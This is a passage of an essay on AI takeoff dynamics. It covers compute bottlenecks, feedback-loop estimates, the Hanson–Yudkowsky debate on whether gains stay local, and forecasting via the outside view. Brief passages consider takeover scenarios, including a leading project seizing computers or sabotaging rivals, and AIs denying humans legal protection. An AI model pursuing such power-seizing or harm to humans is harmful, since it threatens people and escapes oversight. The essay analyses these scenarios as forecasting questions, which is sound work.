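The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 100 large experiments at a time. It then develops AIs that can do the thinking of a million researchers. The AIs produce far more ideas, but the company can still test only 100 at a time. If an idea must be tested at full scale before it is useful, the extra thinking helps only with choosing and designing those experiments.

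Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing start out equally important, and the amount of computing stays fixed.

| Increase in thinking | Increase in research effort if σ = 0.5 | Increase in research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 4.3× |
| 1,000,000× | Just under 2× | About 250,000× |

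If σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, and growth still accelerates if *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort soon stops rising however many AIs the company adds. Growth can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning research gets easier as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025) find this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, because a constant number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

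In the borderline case where σ is exactly 1, more thinking always helps, but only in proportion to its importance relative to computing. If the two matter equally, *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period, and they measured how much the companies responded by using more computing per employee. The response was large, which gave a σ of 2.58 and suggested that computing and labor can easily substitute for each other.

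They then ran the analysis again, this time counting the experiments that a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even though computing got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

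The same observations can support very different conclusions, and the data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu didn't have yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't affect σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of research and training, but the discrepancy is still a reason to doubt the data.

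The choice between the two analyses depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over reliably to large models, a company with enough compute for 100 large experiments can run 100,000 small ones. Whitfill and Wu show that a constant advantage of this kind doesn't affect their conditions for an explosion. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments could partly avoid the bottleneck.

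Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the computing experiments need, but this relieves the bottleneck only if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the best models. Suppose an algorithm halves the computing needed for a given result. A company can then repeat last year's experiments with half the computing. But it can also train a better model with the same computing as before, and an experiment close to the size of that model needs no less computing than it used to.

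Some improvements also depend on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the efficiency of pretraining, the first long stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An AI with a fixed supply of chips might therefore discover excellent algorithms but have too little computing power to use them. But human researchers may have found these algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips were scarce, they or their AI successors would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

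The supply of chips need not stay fixed. A company with more capable AI can earn more money and buy more computing, which improves its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the first, so the two together can be strong enough even if software alone is not. They expect this wider economic loop to be slower, and it has to wait for new chip factories.

### When humans still do part of the work

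The calculation so far assumes that AIs do all the research. If humans always had to do 10 percent of it, research could never go more than 10 times faster, and the acceleration would end. But as AI improves and the human share falls, the limit rises to 20 times at 5 percent and 100 times at 1 percent.

Whether growth accelerates depends on how quickly the human share of research tasks shrinks. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets each chip do more AI research and also reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Let μ (mu) be the percentage by which this share falls when the technology improves by 1 percent. In the simplest version of such a model, AIs finish their tasks instantly and humans do the rest at a constant speed. Research effort then rises in proportion to *A*^μ instead of *A*, and growth accelerates only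 if μ × λ exceeds β.

This can make a big difference. In the 41-month example, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. If μ is also 0.5, each fourfold improvement in the software halves the human share, but growth is still only exponential, with every doubling taking 12 months. If μ is any lower, growth slows down.

Something similar happens if AI is good at improving only parts of the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will produce growth spurts that may not last.

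Current AI agents seem to fit this description. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that help pick apples but take only the low-hanging fruit. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but it had nearly stopped making progress by the time it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human programmers needed roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on one unusually well-defined problem, so they are weak evidence about future models, which may find much harder improvements.

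### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop without working out exactly how humans, AIs and chips combine. They multiplied three numbers:

1. The returns to research, *r*. They took this to be about 1, because software efficiency roughly tripled each year while staff and chips also grew about threefold.
2. The effect of software efficiency on capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points.
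3. The effect of capability on research effort, meaning how much additional research each ECI point makes possible.

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. It had almost no direct evidence for the third number, so it calculated how large that number would have to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each ECI point would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

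For a rough comparison, they used the 16-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and the authors think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. They concluded that the loop was still too weak but getting stronger.

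Different assumptions could easily change this result. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result depends heavily on how fast software has improved, and the paper lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If staff and chips still grow threefold a year, the threshold changes as follows.

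| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | *r* | Additional research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | Pretraining generally | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5× | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | All stages of training, on another estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

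Under the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would already be enough. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The gain in productivity is just as uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated it at between 1.4-fold and twofold. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging implied a gain of more than twofold. Over the same 16 points, a twofold gain is about 4 percent per point and a 1.4-fold gain is about 2 percent. At those rates, the loop would have to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the 15 percent threshold.

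Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reached a similar figure in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, calculating that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is that AI does much worse at real research than at benchmarks. Inside OpenAI, models succeeded 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take a human about 15 minutes, whereas benchmark trends suggested they could do so on tasks that take around four hours. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might do the same.

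His evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI could take over research soon, but it is less informative about how much the next improvement in AI would add. Suppose AI can do nine of a project's ten steps, but a person has to check the results and carry out the tenth. Many small improvements may save little time, and then one that removes the last human step may save a lot. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the benefit per point is rising, and that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

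The estimates therefore disagree less than they seem to. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI can do all AI research, while Naam and Cunningham's group use data from a period when humans still do much of it. The loop could easily be too weak now and strong enough later. Whitfill and Wu's two results conflict more seriously, because they concern the same companies in the same years. Resolving that conflict would take better information about how companies divide their computing and what they gain from each part. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments in which companies randomly give teams more researchers or more chips. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers or twice as many chips.

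### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has supported well enough. Accelerating growth, sustained until machines are far more intelligent than humans, would be extraordinary, he says, so the claim that it will happen needs strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite. Good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the fastest parts of a process, and physical resources run out. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only steady gains in performance, as with the ratings of chess programs.

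Thorstad criticizes Chalmers, among others. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He pointed out that even fairly small differences in intelligence between people, such as between Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what they can design. Thorstad objects that this is very weak evidence about what happens over many generations of machines, because a pattern can hold near the human level and fail soon beyond it.

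The best reply is that an explosion is possible even if research gets harder. The growth equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, and still allows acceleration when *r* is above 1. In computer chips, research became 18 times harder while *r* was about 5. Confidence that AI will *not* accelerate also depends on an assumption about *r*, and the estimates for AI software don't support that confidence either.

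The chess example is weaker than it looks, because usefulness may accelerate even while a score rises steadily. The ECI also rises by roughly equal steps each time computing is multiplied by the same factor. If every point makes research 15 percent more productive, then 5 points double research effort and 50 points increase it about a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, as long as one uses the same scale throughout.

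Even a short acceleration can matter. In the example with β at 0.5, software becomes 32 times as efficient in less than three years, and it stays that efficient even if it never improves again.

Still, these replies show only that an explosion is possible. Yudkowsky predicted a jump within weeks or hours, which would require *r* to stay well above 1 through many doublings while each cycle became extremely short. The estimates of *r* come from periods when humans did nearly all the research, and they give little reason to assume that λ and β would keep the same values once AIs did it instead. Thorstad is right that this is weak support for a confident forecast of explosive growth.

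## Whether the gains would stay in one project

Even if returns to research are high enough for growth to accelerate, the gains may not stay in one project. Suppose *r* is 2, so AI research keeps speeding up. If a hundred companies share every discovery, they all speed up together, but if one company makes most of the discoveries and keeps them secret, it pulls away from the rest.

Hanson found this part of Yudkowsky's forecast the hardest to accept. As the 2008 debate wound down, he wrote that "the real sticking point" seemed to be locality. He spread his reasons over many posts, and they amount to the following argument:

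1. General ability depends on a great deal of knowledge and on many small tools, each useful for only some tasks.
2. Raising it therefore takes many separate improvements, few of them large.
3. No project can make most of these improvements alone, so each one buys from the others, copies them and learns from leaks.
4. Projects that draw on the same improvements grow at similar rates, as cities and firms usually do.

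Yudkowsky thought instead that a few insights into how minds work account for most of the value. He expected AIs with different designs to have trouble trading improvements, and he expected a small lead to grow as the leader got better at improving itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more about the forces involved than this contrast suggests. In one of the posts they published as a book, Hanson listed about fifteen conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Gaps widen when competitors start with unequal resources, when one win makes the next easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They narrow when competitors need supplies from one another, follow the same standards or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He said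 he paid most attention to this and to the advantage that earlier wins bring.

### Many abilities or one

A 2011 post by Hanson, which Arjun Panickssery includes in the online collection *Our Future*, describes a person who discovers the beginnings of a grand theory of "betterness". The theory makes this person better at business, investing and politics, and also at improving the theory. After a few rounds of improvement, the person rules the world. The story sounds silly because being better is not a single skill that someone could have a theory of. Hanson thought the same about intelligence, which he took to be a name for being good at many mental tasks. Raising it requires improving many abilities, and there is rarely a quick way to do that.

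Hanson allowed for an exception when a drug leaves a person barely able to think, since removing the drug improves nearly all of their mental abilities at once. But Yudkowsky could answer that ordinary human minds are under several such restrictions. He pointed out that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. A mind that ran a hundred times faster would be quicker at chess, law and chemistry without a separate improvement for each. Hanson's objection applies better to the quality of thought than to its speed.

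### Content and architecture

Hanson put the disagreement in terms of content and architecture. A system's content is its many small parts, such as facts and particular skills, which people can add or replace one at a time. Its architecture is the overall design that the other parts depend on. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, a large community that shares what it learns will usually outpace a project working alone, but if it improves mostly through better architecture, one project with the right idea might get far ahead of the community.

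Hanson's favorite example of a project that focused on content was Cyc, a long effort led by Douglas Lenat to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Lenat, who had earlier built Eurisko, wrote with a colleague in 1993 that content was the bottleneck in AI and that they changed Cyc's code only when new content forced them to. Hanson thought that anyone who believed Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take his conclusion seriously.

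Yudkowsky replied that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random label to see what it could still do. A chess computer would play just as well. Cyc would have a list of statements linking one meaningless label to another, with nothing to connect any of them to France or Paris. Hanson answered that the same replacement would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it is a poor test of knowledge used in conversation.

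Content may still matter even though one way of storing it failed. A newborn baby has roughly the same architecture as an experienced surgeon but can't operate. Architecture matters too, since a chimpanzee raised in the surgeon's home would not become a surgeon. Hanson attributed the difference between humans and other primates to slightly different mental tools, which let us pass on innovations and build up a culture. If he is right, there is little reason to expect a second jump of that kind from an AI that already learns from human culture.

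To show how much good architecture would have to achieve, Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each making the AI twice as effective, just enough to help it find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even this would be nowhere near enough, and asked what evidence there was that so many powerful insights existed. He wrote in 2014 that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

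A project gains a lasting lead only from something that others can't easily get, though both debaters tended to treat an innovation's importance as a guide to who would benefit. An employee can easily remember a powerful insight that fits into one paragraph and take it to a rival, but a thousand small tricks are much harder to take. Architecture could therefore be as powerful as Yudkowsky believed and still spread quickly, while a large, private stock of content could keep one company ahead for years. Yudkowsky came close to this point when he told Hanson that whether compact insights exist is a different question from how soon people will find them and how large a group it will take.

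### One general AI or many services

Lumpiness can also concern the range of tasks one system performs. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, supplied by different firms. One might translate languages, another design software and a third test it. No single service's job would be broad enough to make it a threat to the world.

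Hanson liked the idea, and in a post in *Our Future* he compared the objections to an old mistake about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, but most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would grow that large. Firms make a product themselves when it needs close coordination with the rest of their work, and otherwise often do better to buy it.

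Drexler's critics thought AI would need a great deal of close coordination. Rohin Shah pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained to do a whole task at once had overtaken those made of separately designed parts. Richard Ngo added that many services would need the same basic faculties, so it would be more efficient to combine those services. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2008 that an AI that did biology research as well as a human would also be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can make other things.

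Large language models are evidence for the critics' view on this point, because a single model can write a poem, correct a program and explain a contract. But a general AI need not be the only one. If ten companies each own a model that can do every job, the gains are still spread over ten companies. Shah and Ngo's objections therefore give more reason to expect broad AI systems, but little more reason to expect one project to outgrow the others.

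### How large innovations are

*How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (Hanson, 2018) gives what Hanson considered the main reason to expect local progress, which is that AI might advance in unusually few, large steps. When steps are larger and fewer, luck alone can put one team further ahead of the others. Suppose ten equally good teams make discoveries at random. If progress consists of 1,000 small discoveries of equal value, each team makes about 100 and the luckiest makes about 115. If the same progress comes in ten large discoveries, three or four teams typically make none, while the luckiest makes two or three.

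Hanson argued that research on innovation clearly shows that most of the value of innovation usually lies in many small improvements. He acknowledged nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. A reader of the post added that the bomb came from small steps. None of the earlier improvements in its design produced an explosion, and then all the improvements together produced one equal to about 22,000 tons of TNT. Hanson accepted something similar for emulations, since one that almost works is not very useful.

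AI research could have such a threshold too, since even a slight improvement might suddenly speed it up by removing the last step that needs a person. The first company to make that improvement would have the faster research to itself until its rivals made it too.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used none of the knowledge that human players had built up over centuries, and it became stronger than earlier versions that had learned from human games.

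Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated human knowledge to keep AI from advancing quickly, but a fairly simple design had done better without that knowledge. A single laboratory had also pulled far ahead, although Hanson's view implied it would need components from across the economy. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far stronger than any human, without the kind of self-improvement debated in 2008.

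Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change anyone's view of the usual size of advances, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be better evidence. His argument is right if the old estimate rests on a long record. Geologists have studied many earthquakes, but AI research was only about sixty years old in 2017, and a single surprise should count for more when the record is short.

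But Go is a very favorable case. Its rules are fixed and fully known, so a program can play millions of practice games at almost no cost and learn immediately who won. A program that designs drugs can't find out this way whether a drug is safe. Go also wasn't an important market where many companies were already spending heavily, and a well-funded team can get further ahead when few others are trying. AlphaGo Zero shows that an AI can sometimes manage without knowledge that took people centuries to collect, but it is much weaker evidence that one project could outgrow the rest of the world across most kinds of work.

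When Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, Hanson suggested counting citations. Important papers get cited more, and the distribution of citations looks nearly the same in most fields once the counts are adjusted for each field's average. If progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should have an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted they would not.

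He noticed a weakness in the test. Researchers might cite papers according to their rank instead of their value, so the best paper in a field would get the same share of citations whether it was ten times as valuable as the next best or only 10 percent more valuable. He suggested patents as another source of data. But neither papers nor patents would include the advances that matter most for a local takeoff, which are the ones a company keeps secret.

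### Trading what AIs learn

Another reason Yudkowsky expected gains to stay in one project was that AIs would find it hard to share them. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it. Each then stores whatever it learns about apples in terms the other can't read, even if both started with the same program. The problem is worse if their architectures differ. An AI could therefore install an improvement in its own code far more easily than it could adapt the improvement for another AI. Yudkowsky allowed that some general insights would be worth selling, and that superintelligent AIs might eventually overcome the difficulty.

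Hanson answered that young technologies nearly always come in incompatible varieties and later converge. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people find out what works, most producers adopt similar designs, and those who stick to unusual ones tend to lose out. He expected AI developers with real customers to share standards and content much more than academic researchers did.

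Language models have made the translation problem less important than Yudkowsky expected. It is still hard to insert one model's knowledge of chemistry into a model with a different design, but both can learn chemistry from the same textbooks, and one can learn from text the other has written. Anyone who obtains the file with a model's learned connections can copy everything it knows without understanding any of it. The main barriers to sharing are now a company's decision to keep its models and methods secret and its ability to protect them from theft.

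The same models fit neither of the original positions well. In 2022 Hanson acknowledged that relatively simple architectures trained on very large amounts of data had produced impressive results on a wide range of tasks. He thought this suggested that architecture mattered substantially, though not obviously more than in earlier AI systems. But he had also said in 2008 that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on human text. Many companies can collect much the same text, so the need for a lot of content hasn't so far meant that one company gets it all.

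### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is growing. The table shows how far ahead a project is if its rival follows the same path three months later.

| Time that capability takes to double | The leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19× |
| 3 months | 2× |
| 1 month | 8× |
| 1 week | About 8,000× |

When two projects grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. The ratio rises if growth speeds up and the rival remains the same amount of time behind. If capability doubles every year, a project three months ahead of its rival is 19 percent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead makes it eight times as capable.

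Yudkowsky's version of Moore's Law, with the engineers running on their own chips, is an extreme example. The speed of the chips is 1/(*C* − *t*), so if the leader has *m* months left before its speed becomes infinite on paper, it is

1 + 3/*m*

times as fast as a rival three months behind. With two years left, this is just 1.125. With three months left it is 2, and with one week left it is 14. No large discovery is needed anywhere along the way, so Hanson was too quick to treat lumpy progress as the main route to a local takeoff.

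Physical limits would eventually stop the leader, and three months later the rival would reach the same limits. The lead would then be gone, unless the leader had used it to do something lasting, such as taking over computers, buying up the supply of chips or sabotaging its competitors. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made many of these ideas widely known, therefore compared the delay between projects with the length of the takeoff. Countries often developed nuclear weapons and rockets years apart. If the whole takeoff lasts a few months, a project that is years ahead could finish before anyone else has begun.

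A project can also be ahead of each rival without being ahead of all of them combined. Suppose capability doubles every month and eight rivals, each as large as the leader, are all three months behind. Each has an eighth of the leader's capability, so together they match it. Yudkowsky would object to adding them up, because four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human. He is probably right about tasks that depend on the best single idea, but numbers matter more for tasks such as running factories or defending computer networks.

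The calculation is much less favorable for a small project. Suppose it starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's capacity, and the rest of the world starts growing at the same rate three months later. To overtake everyone else in those three months, the project has to double its capacity ten times, or about once every nine days. If it can double only once a month, it will have less than a hundredth of the rest of the world's capacity when the others start growing. From then on both grow at the same rate, so it will never catch up.

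### Why the rest of the world would not keep up

Hanson raised this difficulty in 2014, in a post that *Our Future* also includes. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate. If better software helps people write still better software, it helps people outside the project as well as inside it. A project that isolates itself can keep others from using its discoveries, but it gives up the income from selling them. Hanson asked what could give one small team such an enormous advantage.

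Secrecy alone gives a small team very little advantage. Suppose a project does 5 percent of the world's AI research and publishes none of it, while everyone else publishes everything. The project can use all the findings and the others can use 95 percent of them, so it has only about 5 percent more to work with. If it did half of all the research, it would have twice as much to work with as the others, and if it did 90 percent, it would have ten times as much.

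AI that does research could push a project from the first of these situations towards the last. A company with 5 percent of the world's research chips, whose AI gets eight times as much research out of each chip as its rivals do, would do about 30 percent of all the research. By keeping its results secret, it would have roughly 40 percent more findings than its rivals, which would help it increase its share further. A project with the same eightfold advantage but only 0.1 percent of the chips would do less than 1 percent of the research, and secrecy would hardly help it.

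Hanson's objection is therefore strong against the scenario that he and Yudkowsky usually discussed, in which a small team goes from obscurity to world domination within weeks. It is much weaker against a large company that already has a sizable share of the chips and a lead of several months. Governments and competitors would have been watching such a company for years, but most of the gains could still end up there.

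### Gaps between AI companies

In May 2022 Hanson observed that the best language models were not much better than the second and third best. He called this weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly better than all others.

Today's close race is weak evidence against one project pulling far ahead later, because both sides of the debate should expect a close race while people still do most of the research. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a three-month lead makes a company's software about 32 percent more efficient, and a rival can make up for that by using about a third more chips. A company that would later pull far ahead would therefore look much like its competitors at this stage.

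The same caution applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the best of these are six months behind the best model overall. If efficiency triples every year, they have about 58 percent of the leader's efficiency, which is enough to keep most useful abilities widely available. If efficiency doubles every month, they have less than 2 percent. Whether the delay would stay at six months depends on what causes it. If developers need that long to understand and copy a rival's methods, AI could speed up the copying. If they are waiting for chips, better AI won't help them much until someone builds more factories.

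A company's internal models matter more once AI does the research, because an unreleased model that was mainly a future product then also does the work of building the next model. If a company uses each model for three months before releasing it, a rival that matches every release on the day it comes out looks level but is three months behind. Public rankings can't show this lead, which is the one that would gain the most value during a takeoff.

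The cost of training matters in both periods. If one attempt at a leading model costs a billion dollars, only a few companies and governments can take part, so discoveries can spread to fewer projects. High costs make Yudkowsky's small, unnoticed project less plausible, but they also remove many of the competitors that Hanson expected to keep the leader in check. Once AIs had replaced human researchers, they would still need chips to run on, so ownership of chips would continue to limit who could keep up.

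All of this assumes that the AI that takes over research will resemble the models that companies are now competing to build. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this, proposing that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, not yet discovered, that will be far more powerful than language models. If turning that discovery into a powerful AI took very little further research, the takeoff would probably be extremely sharp and local even without recursive self-improvement, and nobody would have used such an AI for ordinary work beforehand. The current gaps between companies would then hardly matter. But Hanson doubted that such a core exists. Its discoverer would also need to keep it secret, for only a short time if the essay is right about how little work would remain, or for much longer if it is wrong.

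### If AIs share the gains with one another

Yudkowsky thought that humans could lose even if no single AI got ahead. In the post where he argued that gains would stay local, he also considered what would happen if he was wrong and many AIs traded improvements freely. People can't install such improvements in their own brains, he argued, so they would be like a country that none of the new technology could reach. Fast AIs would have little reason to hire humans, because explaining a job to one would take longer than doing it.

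Hanson replied that AIs would still need property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing all the humans would threaten those institutions. This argument is reasonable as long as the same rules cover everyone. But people have often kept strict laws among themselves while denying outsiders their protection, and AIs that could reliably tell humans from AIs might do the same. A shared takeoff would avoid giving one project control over everyone else, but whether humans kept a share of the gains would depend on human laws and the AIs' goals.

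## The outside view as a forecasting method

Hanson had a general reason for preferring to forecast AI from how past innovations had turned out. In a 2007 post, he suggested that most, perhaps all, ways to overcome bias let an outside view overrule an inside view. He drew on psychological research into much smaller forecasting problems, such as how long it takes to write a textbook.

### The textbook committee

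In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he then asked everyone to write down privately how long the full draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

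One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him how similar teams had fared after reaching the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox already knew about those other teams when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's.

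The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman thinks the team went wrong by extrapolating from its first chapters, which were the easiest, and by leaving out setbacks that nobody could foresee, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each setback may be too unlikely to plan for, but there are many of them. If 20 independent setbacks each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. Past projects ran into setbacks too, so their completion times include the delays even if nobody can list the causes.

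Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the outside view, though people often tell this story as proof that the method works. He recommends the outside view as a starting point, which a forecaster can then adjust. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the average for the city's women, and guess higher on learning that her son is the star of his school's basketball team.

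### Experiments on the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it in five studies of university students.

They first asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55.5, leaving out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own prediction. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49 days on average, and fewer than half finished by then. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than others usually did.

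A second study found the same bias in everyday tasks such as writing essays and fixing a bicycle. Students were 74 percent sure, on average, that they would finish their school projects on time, but they finished only 37 percent on time. In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71 percent of their remarks were about how they planned to do the work, 7 percent about past experience and 3 percent about problems that might come up.

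The fourth study tested a remedy. The researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and divided them into three groups. Students in one group only predicted when they would finish. Those in the second first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. Those in the third also worked out when they would finish this one if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

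| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past made little difference by itself. Linking it to the new task removed the optimism, but individual predictions were no more accurate. If one student finishes two days earlier than predicted and another two days later, their average bias is zero although both predictions were wrong by two days. A government that builds a hundred roads can benefit from unbiased forecasts because the errors partly cancel out. A takeoff would happen only once, so there would be no other errors to offset a mistake in forecasting it.

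The students in the study also reported that they typically finished about 1.3 days before a deadline. If they had relied on that experience alone, those with one week would have predicted 5.7 days and those with two weeks 12.7. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days. Their own predictions, averaged over the three groups, were 3.9 and 7.9 days, so the simple outside view would have overestimated the average time by more than the students underestimated it. The students may have misremembered their past work, or the short assignment may have been unlike it. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged that they had no compelling evidence yet that people could use such memories to predict more accurately.

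In the last study, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. These observers were much more likely to consider past experience and possible problems, but they expected the work to take 8.5 days on average, and it took 6.8.

Other experiments have been more favorable to the outside view, including two that Yudkowsky describes in *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They actually finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished such work. In the other, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

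Yudkowsky concluded that anyone planning a fairly ordinary project should ask how long similar projects took and accept the answer, however long it sounds. So he and Hanson agreed that the outside view is useful for planning, but they disagreed about how far its success there supports using it for something like a takeoff.

### Forecasting the cost of roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure that governments could use. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps:

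1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be truly comparable with the new one.
2. Work out how often past results of each size occurred, such as cost overruns of 10, 30 or 50 percent.
3. Use that distribution to find the most likely result for the new project, or the budget it needs for a chosen level of safety.

For roads, he used 172 completed projects. Eighty percent of them had exceeded their budgets by 32 percent or less, so a planner who accepts a 20 percent risk of an overrun should add 32 percent to the estimate. Railways need larger additions.

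| Accepted risk of going over budget | Addition for roads | Addition for railways |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The planner does not need to know why earlier projects went over budget. Some forecasters are too optimistic, while others deliberately give low figures to win approval. The additions correct for both because they are based on what past projects actually cost.

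The first practical use came in 2004, with a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated that it would cost about £320 million, with £255 million for the work and £64 million for risk and optimism. Consultants added 57 percent to the £255 million and got £400 million. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the consultants' figures came from a class of 46 comparable rail projects, and the forecast led to a re-evaluation of the tram.

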